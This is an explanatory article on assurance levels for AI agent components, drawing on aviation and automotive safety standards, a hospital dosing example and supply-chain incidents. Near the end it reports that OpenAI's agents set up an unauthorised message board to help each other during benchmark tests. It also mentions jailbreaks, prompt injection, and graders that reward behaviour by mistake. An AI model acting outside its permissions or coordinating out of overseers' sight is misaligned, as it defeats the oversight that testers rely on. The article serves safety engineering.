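# Low-assurance components in high-assurance AI systems

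## Assurance levels, and why one weak component can defeat a strong claim

Safety engineers grade the parts of a system by how much harm their failure could cause, and require more evidence for parts in higher grades. This is standard practice in aviation, railways, cars and process plants, where one product has thousands of parts and checking them all to the strictest standard would be too expensive. AI systems have the same problem. A product built around a language model also contains ordinary software, stored data, test rigs and rented services, some of which have been checked much more thoroughly than others.

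In engineering, assurance means justified confidence, based on evidence, that a component does what someone claims it does. A system is high-assurance if its developer makes a strong claim about it and can support that claim. Low-assurance components, which have little such support, become a problem when the strong claim about the system depends on them.

### The parts of an AI agent

An agent is an AI system that works through a task in many steps and acts on its surroundings as it goes. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop that most designs share. The agent observes its environment, reasons about what to do, acts, records the outcome in memory, and repeats this until a stopping condition is met. The language model makes the decisions in this loop. The rest is software, data and services that often come from other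 teams or companies.

Suppose an electricity company uses an agent to plan repairs. The agent reads fault reports, picks a line to switch off and drafts the switching order that a control room carries out. Each separately built part of the agent counts as a component.

| Component | What it does in the repair-planning agent |
| --- | --- |
| Model | Reads the text in front of it and produces the next step, such as a plan, a request to a tool or a draft order |
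| Scaffold, or harness | Builds the model's prompts, runs its tool calls and keeps its state between steps |
| Tool | Does a job when the model calls it, such as looking up a line or submitting an order |
| Interface | Carries information between parts or to people, such as the screen on which an engineer approves an order |
| Dataset | Supplies examples for training and testing, or facts to work from, such as the register of lines |
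| Test environment | Imitates the real network, so that developers can watch the agent without risk |
| Supporting service | Provides logins, permissions, logs, storage or network connections |

Some systems use several agents, which exchange messages and often share a memory. Al-Refai and colleagues warn that a minor error in one agent's output can spread through the others. They also hold that trustworthiness cannot be a fixed property of the model or of any single piece of software, because an agent acts through tools over long periods and its actions have effects outside the computer. In their survey, they argue this from the way agents work and do not measure it. The repair planner illustrates the point, since a flawless model that reads an out-of-date register will still switch off the wrong line.

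### Criticality, assurance and the leak between them

A component's criticality is how bad the consequences are if it fails. This depends on what people use the component for, so testing does not change it. Assurance depends on what people have shown about the component, and it can be low even where criticality is high. For example, one wrong row in the register of lines could send a repair crew to a live conductor, yet the only evidence that the register is accurate may be the care of the clerk who updates it.

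The technical literature does not reliably distinguish these ideas. Burns and Davis (2017), in *A Survey of Research into Mixed Criticality Systems*, use "criticality" for the level of assurance against failure that a component needs, which combines the consequence of failure with the evidence it calls for. Graydon and Bate, in *Safety Assurance Driven Problem Formulation for Mixed-Criticality Scheduling*, reviewed several published versions of one scheduling problem and found the word used to mean integrity level, importance and confidence. This ambiguity matters on a real project because a component marked "high" might be very important, need strong evidence, or already have it, and only the last is a reason to rely on it.

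A leak happens when a claim that needs strong evidence comes to depend on a component with weak evidence behind it, often without anyone deciding that it should. Suppose a junior engineer at the electricity company wrote the network simulator in a fortnight for a sales demonstration, and nobody checked its map against the real network, which was sensible for a demonstration. A year later the safety team runs ten thousand trial orders through the same simulator, finds no dangerous ones, and reports that the agent does not cut power to hospitals. The simulator's code hasn't changed, but its criticality has risen because a safety claim now depends on it. If its map still shows a hospital's backup line that the company took down years ago, every trial that cuts the hospital's only remaining line will count as a pass, however many trials the team runs.

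Leaks also occur through data, as with the register, and through shared infrastructure, as when a web reader runs under the same account as the tool that submits switching orders.

Simple arithmetic shows why one weak part can defeat a strong claim. If a safe order requires both a correct inference from the model and a correct row in the register, an error in either can produce a bad order. With a model that is wrong once in 100,000 orders and a register that is wrong once in 100, the agent drafts a bad order about once in 100. Cutting the model's error rate tenfold lowers the overall rate only from roughly 1.001 per cent to 1.0001 per cent.

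### Integrity levels in figures

An integrity level specifies how much rigour a system or component requires, based on how critical it is. IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels (SILs), with SIL 4 the strictest. Carmakers use ASIL A to D under ISO 26262, which adapts IEC 61508 to road vehicles. Aircraft makers use design assurance levels (DALs) A to E, where A is the strictest. The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010, and a third should appear in early 2027, according to the 61508 Association's *Standards Development*.

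IEC 61508 assigns each level a range of dangerous failures per hour for safety functions that run continuously or are needed more than once a year. The last column below converts the upper limit of each range into years of continuous running.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Upper edge of the band |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | one failure in about 11 years |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | one failure in about 114 years |
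| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | one failure in about 1,140 years |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | one failure in about 11,400 years |

*Understanding the Use, Misuse and Abuse of Safety Integrity Levels* (Redmill, 2000) describes how engineers determine a safety integrity level (SIL). They identify the equipment's hazards, estimate each risk and compare it with the risk they are prepared to tolerate. A safety function must reduce the risk to the tolerable level, and the size of that reduction determines the SIL. Functions that act only when something goes wrong have their own scale. At SIL 4, such a function may fail at most once in 10,000 demands. At that rate, one demand a year would lead to one accident in 10,000 years. Redmill says such calculations require a very strong argument that the equipment and its protection fail independently. A monitor that consulted the same faulty register as the repair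 planner would not meet that requirement.

DO-178C, the main guidance document for airborne software, sets a number of objectives for each assurance level, whereas IEC 61508 sets a limit on the rate or probability of failure. Each objective is a result that the developer must reach and document. For some objectives, someone other than the person who did the work must check it.

| Software level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Of these, with an independent check |
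| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Catastrophic: deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries, or a crew much less able to fly | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major: a significantly smaller safety margin | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor: inconvenience or slightly more work for the crew | 26 | 2 |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | 0 |

The US aviation regulator, the FAA, accepts DO-178C as one way, though not the only way, to meet its rules for software. Under the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), the minimum level depends on how severe a failure would be, and the developer should then satisfy every objective for that level. Level A has two more objectives than level B, and twelve more objectives need an independent check. At level C, the tests must execute every statement, and at level B they must produce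 every outcome of every decision. Level A also requires them to show that each condition inside a decision can change the outcome on its own.

### Why a software level is not a failure rate

Per-hour failure rates suit parts that wear out. A valve maker can count how many valves stick and calculate a rate. Software does not wear out. All its faults come from specification, design or coding, and are present from the start. Australia's defence aviation safety authority, DASA, says that software fails consistently whenever the same inputs or conditions recur, and concludes that nobody can express software risk as a likelihood. Its assessors look for the worst credible failure instead.

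Testing alone is not a practical way to show that software meets the higher levels. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a program stays under the SIL 3 ceiling of 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, a developer would need to run it for about 30 million hours without a dangerous failure, or some 3,400 years on a single machine, in conditions that matched real use throughout. So for software, each level specifies how carefully people must work. The 61508 Association's *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010 (Edition 2)* (2023), a guide for developers and assessors, repeats an informal scale from the standard. At SIL 1 and 2, field trials and tests that rest on judgement can be enough. SIL 3 calls for objective acceptance criteria where they are available, such as a measure of how much of the program the tests cover. SIL 4 calls for the highest rigour available,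 with formal proof at the top of the scale. The validation plan also needs a more independent reviewer as the level rises: an independent person at SIL 1, an independent department at SIL 2, and an independent organisation at SIL 3 and 4.

It is uncertain how much this work improves reliability. Graydon and Bate find little or no direct evidence that the development process is a strong predictor of reliability, and they note that a developer may depart even from highly recommended techniques if an assessor agrees. Redmill adds that a team can follow the right process carefully and still miss the target, and that it has no way to prove it met the target. "SIL 3 software" therefore describes the work that people did. A SIL also does not reflect everything an owner might care about, so a component whose failure would ruin the business but hurt nobody can properly have a low one. The levels are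 useful because they make a team decide, before it starts, how much evidence the possible harm calls for, and because they give an outsider something definite to check.

AI developers can measure how often a model errs on a test set, but that error rate applies only to those inputs, and a change of users, tools or prompts can change it. The rate may also be far too high. An agent that takes 100 consequential actions an hour and gets one in a thousand dangerously wrong has 0.1 dangerous failures per hour, which is ten thousand times the ceiling for SIL 1.

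### The highest-level rule

Components rarely fail in isolation. Graydon and Bate give a simple example in which two functions run on one processor, and a fault in the less important one writes to a random memory address that belongs to the other. Standards address this with a default rule. Under the 61508 Association's guidance for assessors, if software implements safety functions of different SILs, all of it belongs to the highest SIL unless the design shows adequate independence between the functions. The same rule covers software with no safety function. A developer who wants a lower level for any of the software must justify it and document the justification.

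A mixed-criticality system is one in which components of different criticality share hardware, software or data. An airliner that carries both flight controls and passenger entertainment is an example, and so is nearly any AI agent. *Mixed Criticality Systems* (Burns and Davis, 2026) is a 114-page review of the research since a 2007 paper by Vestal on scheduling such systems. For the repair planner, the rule means that if the web reader, the document parser and the tool that submits switching orders all run in one process under one account, the parser needs the same rigour as the switching tool.

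A team can either raise the weak component's assurance level, by doing the missing work, or separate it from the higher-assurance component. The FAA accepts software developed to Level 2 under an earlier version of the guidance for use at levels B, C and D, but the developer must upgrade it for level A. Separating the component means showing that its faults cannot reach the higher-assurance one, which engineers call freedom from interference. For this, the 61508 Association wants every shared resource separated, including memory, processor time, and input and output.

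The choice between raising a component's assurance level and separating it from the rest of the system usually depends on which takes less effort. Larger components take more work to raise, while the work of separating a component is mainly in building the boundary, so a large, untidy component with a narrow connection is a good candidate for separation. The 61508 Association also advises keeping the safety-related part of the software as small as practicable, because a small part is likely to contain fewer errors and is easier to test.

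Developers can seldom raise the model itself to the required assurance level. EN 50716, the European standard for railway software, recommends against machine learning at every integrity level. IEC 61508 does let a developer combine a weaker element with others so that the combination reaches the required level. Redmill describes a British defence standard that accepted two independent SIL 3 components for a SIL 4 function, provided that the element combining their outputs was SIL 4.

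### The safety case and the order of the work

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. For the repair planner, it might start from the claim that no order will put power on a line where a crew is working, divide that into smaller claims about the model, the register and the approval screen, and attach evidence to each. A good case makes weak components easier to find. For example, it lists the simulator under the claim that depends on it, so a reviewer can ask who checked the simulator's map.

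Each step depends on the one before. The team lists the components and classifies each by what its failure would cause, since nobody can spot an under-checked component without a level to compare it with. It then separates components of different levels. Next it controls the data that must still cross the boundaries, because isolating the computer that holds the register does not make the rows correct. The team can sensibly admit reused and third-party parts only after these steps, because it must know the level and conditions of use they have to meet before it can judge their evidence. Where a part still falls short, as the model often will, the team compensates with other safeguards. It then sets out the whole argument in a safety case and maintains that case for as long as the system runs, since a new model version, an extra tool or a second use for an old simulator can undo any earlier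 step.

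## Listing the components and setting the level each one needs

A team sets levels by working backwards from harm. It lists the hazards, which are states of the system that could lead to harm, and traces each one to the functions that could cause it or fail to prevent it. It traces those functions to the components that carry them out, and gives each component the level required by the worst hazard it could contribute to. Teams that start from the components tend to rate each one by its everyday job and miss the damage it could do outside that job. The list of components should therefore record which accounts each one runs under, what it can write to and who relies on its output.

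The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, published a worked example of the method for automated lane centring, which steers a car to keep it in its lane. The analysts drew the system's boundary and wrote down their assumptions. They then did a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), asking what would happen if each function were lost, too strong, too weak, intermittent, in the wrong direction, unrequested or stuck. They combined the results with those from STPA, a method for finding unsafe commands between parts, and identified five hazards, including steering too little to stay in the lane.

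The analysts turned each hazard into a safety goal with the same level. A goal that covered several hazards would take the strictest of their levels. They then examined the parts and found 53 ways in which the lane-centring system and the systems connected to it could fail, along with 211 faults that could cause those failures. They wrote 47 functional safety requirements.

The analysts gave no credit for backups or duplicate sensors when they rated the hazards. They added these only when writing the requirements, and they advise repeating the hazard analysis once a design includes them. This is a good rule for AI teams, who often defend a weak part by pointing to a filter or a human reviewer. A safeguard is also a component that can fail. If the team counts it while rating hazards, the weak part gets a low assurance level and nobody asks what level the safeguard needs.

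### How ISO 26262 derives a level

ISO 26262, the road-vehicle standard, derives an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from three ratings. Severity is how badly people could be hurt. Exposure is how often the car is in a situation where the failure would be dangerous. Controllability is whether the driver or anyone else could avoid the harm by reacting in time.

| Rating | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
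| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Severity (S) | No injuries | Light or moderate injuries | Severe injuries, survival probable | Fatal injuries, or survival uncertain | |
| Exposure (E) | Incredible | Very low probability | Low | Medium | High |
| Controllability (C) | Controllable in general | Simply controllable | Normally controllable | Difficult or impossible to control | |

The standard combines the three ratings in a grid, but adding the numbers gives the same result. A total of 10 means ASIL D, the strictest level; 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Anything lower is QM (quality management), meaning ordinary quality control is enough. Jama Software's *What Is an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL)?* explains that an event with a zero in any rating gets no ASIL.

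In one of NHTSA's scenarios, a car travelling at 100 to 130 km/h on a divided highway steers too little and hits a rigid object beside the road while the driver is not paying attention. The crash could kill (S3), cars spend more than a tenth of their operating time in such conditions (E4), and the driver could not recover in time (C3), so the hazard is ASIL D. In a car designed to keep the driver engaged, the same hazard is ASIL B. With the same severity and exposure, the grid gives B only if the situation is simply controllable, so assuming an attentive driver lowers the rating by two levels.

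NHTSA rated the two cases separately because of reports that drivers were misusing such systems. One study found that a disengaged driver took about 0.7 seconds to steer after a warning, and others found that a driver's attention took around ten seconds to return to the road. Steering too much was rated ASIL D even with an attentive driver. The analysts considered 48 driving situations and gave each hazard the most severe level it had in any of them.

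A deadly hazard can still get a low level if the situation is rare and easy to control. The rating also does not depend on how often the component fails. The Volpe Center, the transport research centre that did the work for NHTSA, considers this an advantage of ISO 26262 over IEC 61508. This suits AI developers because they can rate a hazard before they have any idea of the model's error rate.

The example's scope is too narrow to copy for an AI agent, though. Like ISO 26262, it covers only malfunctioning electronics and leaves out cases where a working sensor misreads the road. A language model can propose a lethal dose of a drug while all its hardware and software work correctly, so the same scope would leave an agent's most likely cause of harm out of the analysis.

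### A worked example: the hospital dosing agent

Suppose a hospital uses an agent to adjust drug doses on its general wards. The agent reads test results and letters from other hospitals, looks up the dosing rules and proposes a change. A dose-limit checker rejects any dose above the maximum for the patient's weight and kidney function. Changes that pass go straight into the medication record, and nurses give the doses listed there. A pharmacist reviews the changes the next morning.

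A real project would use the classes in medical-device standards, but the automotive ratings are enough to illustrate the method. Here, controllability means the chance that staff notice and correct an error before it hurts the patient.

| Hazard | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A patient gets a harmful overdose | S3 | E4 | C3 | D |
| A change goes into the wrong patient's record | S3 | E4 | C2 | C |
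| A patient gets too little of a drug | S2 | E4 | C2 | B |
| The agent stops, and staff adjust doses by hand | S1 | E4 | C1 | QM |

Exposure is high throughout because every ward has patients on drugs such as insulin and blood thinners every day. An overdose of blood thinner may cause no symptoms until the patient bleeds, so staff have little chance to step in. But a nurse will usually notice an unfamiliar drug on a patient's chart, and the pharmacist will usually catch an underdose before it does lasting damage.

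The team now traces how the overdose could happen. An error in reading the patient's details, looking up the rule, choosing the dose or writing it to the record could cause it, and an error in comparing the dose with the limit could fail to prevent it. The scaffold is involved in all of these functions because it passes every result along and decides whether the checker runs. The table also includes the package mirror, the hospital's own copy of the outside software libraries the agent uses.

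| Component | First guess | Traced level | How it could lead to an overdose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model | D | D | Chooses too high a dose |
| Scaffold | B, "just plumbing" | D | Gives the model another patient's results, or skips the checker |
| Drug-database tool | B, "read-only" | D | Gives the same wrong limit to the model and the checker |
| Document reader | QM, "converts files" | D | Drops a decimal point from the patient's weight, which raises both the dose and the limit |
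| Dose-limit checker | D | D | Passes a dose that it should reject |
| Record-writing interface | C | D | Enters milligrams instead of micrograms |
| Test environment | QM, "test" | D, as a tool that can miss an error | Passes a version of the agent that gives overdoses |
| Package mirror | QM, "internal" | D, as a tool that can insert an error | Supplies altered code that runs inside the other components |

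The first guesses were right for the model and the checker, which everyone already thought of as dangerous. The other six components all need a higher level than they were first given. Errors in the drug database or the document reader are particularly serious because the checker relies on the same facts as the model, so it will approve the mistake.

Every component here is rated D because each one either feeds into the dose or can alter something that does, so the team has to change the design to bring the levels down. If the hospital also had a dashboard that counted the agent's changes from a nightly copy of the record, the dashboard would be rated QM because it could not affect any dose, however closely managers watched it.

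A team could require a pharmacist to approve each dose before it takes effect. If that made an overdose simply controllable, the hazard would drop from D to B. The wrong-patient hazard, at C, would then be the worst unless the pharmacist caught those errors too. The lane-centring example suggests that a team can claim this reduction only when the design keeps the person engaged. A pharmacist who clicks through 200 approvals in a shift is unlikely to catch an error, much like a driver who has stopped watching the road.

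### Development tools: inserting an error or missing one

The test environment and the package mirror never access patient records. Engineers classify tools like these by how a fault in them could affect the product.

ISO 26262 sets a tool confidence level (TCL) from two ratings, tool impact (TI) and tool error detection (TD). Siemens, which makes chip-design software, explains that a tool is TI1 if the team can argue that it could neither introduce an error nor fail to detect one, and TI2 otherwise. The detection rating is TD1 if the team has high confidence of preventing or detecting a malfunction in the tool, TD2 if it has medium confidence, and TD3 in all other cases. A tool rated TI1 or TD1 is TCL1, while a TI2 tool is TCL2 if it is rated TD2 and TCL3 if it is rated TD3.

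Unlike TCL1 tools, tools at TCL2 and TCL3 need formal qualification, which means evidence that they are fit for the job. The numbering can confuse people because TCL1, which Validas' *What Is the Tool Confidence Level?* calls the highest confidence level, requires the least proof about the tool itself.

According to the testing company Rapita Systems, an aviation software tool needs qualification if a developer uses it to meet a DO-178C objective and nobody verifies its output. DO-330, the companion document on tools, defines five tool qualification levels, with TQL-1 the strictest. A tool's level depends on its possible effect and on the level of the software.

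| What the tool could do | Level A software | Level B | Level C | Level D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Insert an error, because its output becomes part of the software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Miss an error, when the team has also cut other checks or processes because of the tool | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Miss an error, when the team has cut nothing else | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

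The difference between the rows makes sense, because a tool that inserts errors can do harm by itself, while a tool that misses errors does harm only if the software already contains one. LDRA's *DO-330 Test tool qualification for aerospace applications* quotes DO-178C's stated aim that a qualified tool should give at least as much confidence as the work it replaces.

AI developers do not have to follow either scheme, but the distinction applies well to their tools. A grader is a program, often another model, that scores an agent's output. If developers use the scores only to decide whether to release a version, the grader can miss an error. If they also train the model on the scores, the model learns whatever the grader rewards, including behavior it rewards by mistake, so the grader can insert an error. For a system as critical as level A software, training on the scores would move the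 grader from TQL-4 or TQL-5 to TQL-1. Teams should classify each use of a tool separately.

A test environment can miss errors but usually can't introduce them. It needs more scrutiny once the team uses its results to justify cutting back other checks, for instance if the hospital shortens a supervised trial on a ward because the simulated trial went well. A build pipeline, which assembles and publishes the software, can introduce errors into everything it builds.

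Safety analysis tools belong on the list too. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to language-model tools that help engineers find hazards. It identifies hazards such as unlogged model calls, reports emailed with unresolved validation errors, and tampered system descriptions that steer the analysis. A team that asks a model to draft its list of components should add that model to the list.

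### Amazon Q and LiteLLM

In two recent cases, attackers used part of a build pipeline to get malicious code into a widely used AI product.

The first was Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant that programmers install as a code editor extension. The faulty component was the configuration of the automated build service, which compiles and tests the extension's code. The configuration held an access token for the source repository with broader permissions than it should have had. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) reports that in July 2025 an attacker used the token to add malicious code to the repository, and that the code was automatically included in version 1.84.0. AWS says that a syntax error stopped the code from running, so it changed nothing in customers' systems. The company replaced the credentials and released version 1.85.0.

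The attacker's mistake prevented the damage, and AWS's bulletin does not mention any check that would have stopped a working version. In a companion notice about the build service, AWS (2025) warns that builds run contributors' code, which can reach anything the build environment can reach. It advises customers to revoke write permissions unless they are absolutely necessary. After researchers demonstrated another misconfiguration in its open-source build projects, AWS (2026) audited all its open-source repositories and found that no one else had exploited the problem.

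LiteLLM is an open-source package that lets a program call models from many providers in the same way. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), the company's two leaders, give their present understanding of an attack on it. The component at fault was Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's build pipeline used to look for vulnerabilities. The pipeline did not fix the version of Trivy it used, and at some point it ran a compromised one. Every step of the pipeline ran in one shared environment, which also held long-lived credentials for publishing releases. On March 24, 2026, attackers used the stolen credentials to publish two malicious versions of LiteLLM, which collected passwords and access keys from the machines that installed them.

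The malicious versions spread through PyPI, the public index from which most Python programmers install packages. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts more than 119,000 downloads. Some victims may never have chosen LiteLLM. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) warns that other software, such as agent frameworks, could have installed it for them. Customers who used the company's official container image were safe because the image specified an exact version of each package.

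LiteLLM says the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes, but PyPI measured 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine. The longer period fits the download count better, because PyPI puts normal traffic at about 1,700 installs a minute, which would give only 68,000 installs of all versions in 40 minutes.

| | Amazon Q extension | LiteLLM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Component | Automated build service | Security scanner |
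| Its job | Compile and test the code | Find vulnerabilities |
| Its access | A token that could change the source code | An environment that held release credentials |
| Its reach | Everyone who installed version 1.84.0 | More than 119,000 downloads |

In the LiteLLM case, classifying the scanner by its purpose would give a very different level from classifying it by what it could access. A scanner is meant to find problems, so its obvious failure is to miss one, and in aviation that would usually put it at TQL-5, the least demanding level. But this scanner had access to credentials that let an attacker replace the product. If the product were software of the most critical kind, a tool with that access would need TQL-1.

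### Classifying by purpose or by label

The most common mistake in setting a part's level is to classify the part by its purpose, which is easy to do because its name usually describes that purpose. In the hospital, a flaw in the harmless-sounding "document reader" could let a malicious letter change any patient's dose if the reader runs under the same account as the record-writing interface, even if the model never sees the text.

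Another common error is to treat words such as "internal", "test" and "temporary" as levels. "Internal" describes who uses a component, and "temporary" describes how long someone meant to keep it. If an engineer gives the hospital's test environment a password for the live medication record to avoid making up patient data, the test environment can change real doses. A temporary package mirror set up during a network fault can supply bad code to the dose-limit checker within the hour.

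A reviewer can catch many of these errors by asking what permissions the component has. If it is listed as "test tool, low" without the credentials it holds or can read, it is still unclassified. The team also needs to repeat the check whenever permissions change, because a new credential can immediately raise the level a component needs.

Teams can also set levels too high. Most parts of a networked system have some conceivable route to most others, but if a team puts every component at the top level for that reason, the list no longer helps them decide where to focus their effort. A sensible rule is to treat a route as open until someone can show what blocks it, and to keep that evidence with the list.

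### Leveson's objection: accidents without a failed component

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, doubts that engineers can prevent accidents by concentrating on components. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), she argues that more and more losses come from interactions between parts that all work as designed. Software in particular causes losses by doing what its developers wanted in a situation where that is unsafe.

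Leveson's main example is the 2014 explosion at Shell's Moerdijk chemical plant in the Netherlands. Operators were restarting a reactor when unexpected chemical reactions began to produce gas. An automatic protection system closed the line to the flare, where the plant burns off waste gas, to keep liquid out. This also trapped the gas, and the pressure rose until the reactor exploded. She says no physical control failed before the reactor itself gave way. The plant's designers had relied on tests showing that the catalyst would not react with the liquid used to warm the reactor. The catalyst's composition later changed, and nobody repeated the tests.

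The reactor would still have exploded even if its protection system had met the strictest integrity level. A level describes how sure people are that a component does the job they gave it, which doesn't help if they gave it the wrong job.

The same thing could happen with the dosing agent. Suppose it raises a patient's dose of painkiller tablets in the morning and the infusion dose of the same drug in the afternoon. Each change is below the limit for a single order, so the checker passes both, but together they are an overdose. The model followed the dosing rules and the checker met its specification, so a search for broken parts would find nothing.

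The tracing should include interactions. STPA does this by drawing the system as a set of controllers that send commands and receive feedback. For each command, the analysts ask when giving or withholding it would be dangerous, and whether it could come too early or too late, or last too long or not long enough. They then look for what could lead to each unsafe command. In the hospital, the command "enter a dose change" is dangerous when the patient is already getting the drug by another route. The team can turn this into a requirement that the total dose from all routes stays below the limit, and assign that requirement level D. The checker has to enforce it, and whatever supplies the checker with the patient's other orders also becomes level D.

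NHTSA's analysts used STPA alongside a conventional failure analysis, and STPA revealed problems of this kind. In one, the lane-centring computer steers too far because it doesn't account for the turn that stability control is already producing with the brakes.

Leveson describes her approach as an extension of failure analysis, and accepts that many losses still result from component failures. Her argument that the balance has shifted towards interactions between components rests largely on major accidents such as Bhopal and Texas City, which show that these interactions can be disastrous but not how common they are. She also cites a test at a fertiliser plant, where an expert HAZOP team recommended 436 actions and still missed a valve requirement that contributed to a later hydrogen fire. That is good evidence that a careful conventional study can miss an important hazard, though it comes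 from one plant and Leveson is a leading advocate of the rival method.

Tracing interactions is a lot of work. In the lane-centring study, six commands led to 48 unsafe variants and 1,005 possible causes. An agent that can call dozens of tools in any order can combine them in more ways than any team could examine. The hospital can keep the work manageable by allowing only one command to change a dose and studying that command thoroughly.

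## What AI developers verify, and to what standard

Once a team knows what level of assurance each component needs, it has to find out what checks the component has already had. For components from an AI developer, this mostly means reading what the developer publishes. The large developers report on their models at length but publish much less about the scaffolds, tools and research systems around them.

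A developer's safety framework is its policy on which dangerous abilities to test for and what to do if a model has them. A system card reports the tests on a particular model, and a risk report argues that the remaining danger is acceptable.

### What a release depends on

The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the safety framework of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It sets thresholds, most of which describe what a model can do. One is the ability to give people with basic technical training significant help in making chemical or biological weapons. Another is the ability to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. For each threshold, the policy lists the safeguards Anthropic plans to have, such as programs called classifiers that detect and block dangerous requests.

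Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treats the model as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons but not with new ones. The company therefore deployed the model with the expanded biological safeguards it already used for two other models. When a model crosses a threshold, the developer usually adds safeguards rather than stopping the release.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was firmer in its first version, which committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level (GovAI, *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*). Since February 2026, the policy has separated what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.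 It also says it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold, whereas developers of level A aircraft software can read all 71 objectives before writing any code.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also tie safeguards to levels of dangerous capability. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has a safety and security chapter for the most capable models. The chapter similarly tells providers to define risk tiers by model capabilities, though they may add other measures. It also asks them to test a model with scaffolding and tools like those they expect it to have in use.

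Many other test results have no public pass mark. When Anthropic tested models as agents, both in its coding product Claude Code and in settings where the model operates a computer, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than the other models compared. In longer conversations, it also did worse than its predecessor on requests about surveillance and influence operations. Anthropic still released it, which may have been reasonable because the agent tests left out the extra safeguards that Anthropic applies in production. But an outsider cannot tell what result would have stopped the release.

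### Why the thresholds are about capability

Measuring capability makes sense if the worry is a catastrophe that someone causes on purpose. Testers remove the safeguards and give the model good tools and plenty of time, as a determined attacker would. If the model still cannot do the dangerous task, products built on it probably cannot either, so one set of tests covers all of them. The result also holds if someone steals the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, and runs them without the developer's scaffold and classifiers. Anthropic's policy says developers should make a strong argument about theft as well as about misuse of their products.

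This reasoning doesn't apply to harm that requires no special ability. The hospital's dosing agent could kill a patient by writing milligrams instead of micrograms, and it could make that error without reaching any threshold for weapons or automated research. Anthropic limits its policy to catastrophic risks and deals with other harms elsewhere, so the policy is not a standard for every component.

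One of Anthropic's thresholds does depend on how people use the model. It covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets, along with some capacity for independent action and deception. Accounts, tools and the scaffold determine a system's access, so a company could cross this threshold by giving the model more permissions, without changing the model itself. This threshold is the closest one in the policy to an integrity level.

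### The checks on each component

The table sets out what these frameworks and reports, together with the AIUC-1 agent standard described below, say about each kind of component.

| Component | Who tests it | Threshold | Does failure block release? | What is published |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model | The developer, sometimes with outside evaluators | Capability thresholds for catastrophic risks | It usually means stronger safeguards | System cards and risk reports |
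| Scaffold and system prompt | The developer, usually together with the model | None stated | No stated rule | Selected results |
| Tools and connectors | Their makers, the platform that lists them, and outside assessors under AIUC-1 | Listing rules, but no error rate | It can keep a connector out of a directory | Mostly the listing itself |
| User-facing interface | The developer and outside bug hunters | Safeguards must be hard to get round | It can, if the safeguards are too weak for the model | Summaries in system cards |
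| Test environment | The developer | None stated | No stated rule | Little, except after an incident |
| Internal research infrastructure | The developer's own staff | Security goals, largely about theft of models | There may be no release to block | Parts of risk reports, and incident reports |

A system prompt is the standing set of instructions that a scaffold gives the model. Developers test scaffolds and system prompts, but usually as part of a test of the model. The Claude Code tests are an example, and they deserve some credit because they show how the model acts with real tools instead of how it answers questions in isolation. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) outlines a later system card, which includes a report on the model's capabilities from METR, an independent evaluator, and tests of prompt injection in agents, where an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent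 reads.

Connectors link a model to outside services such as email or a database. Anthropic's 2025 rules for its connector directory required developers to label tools that only read data and tools that can destroy it, and to give reviewers a test account. These requirements help reviewers check whether a connector works and whether its developer has described it properly. They don't establish that the data the connector returns is correct, and a later change on its server could make the review out of date.

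Most published testing of interfaces concerns misuse. Anthropic's policy commits it to keep testing for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting round a model's safeguards, and to pay outsiders who find them. It also aims for its own testers to be better at finding potential jailbreaks than all the participants in that programme combined. Anthropic says it found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Opus 5.5. This testing is relevant to someone trying to extract a weapon recipe, but it doesn't measure whether a tired pharmacist will notice a wrong dose on an approval screen. The hospital would have to measure that, for instance by putting known errors into a trial and counting how many the pharmacists catch.

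Test environments need checking for correctness as well as security. OpenAI uses the ExploitGym benchmark to measure whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI reports that no model has solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and its creators had said that some might be impossible. If all 198 are impossible, no model can score above 78 per cent. The unsolved tasks also affected the agents' behaviour. OpenAI's agents set up an unauthorised message board to help each other during the tests, and 93 per cent of the tasks they discussed on it were unsolved ones, which make up only 22 per cent of the benchmark. A known working solution for each task would let testers separate the hard tasks from the broken ones before a run.

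### AIUC-1: an agent standard with mandatory and optional checks

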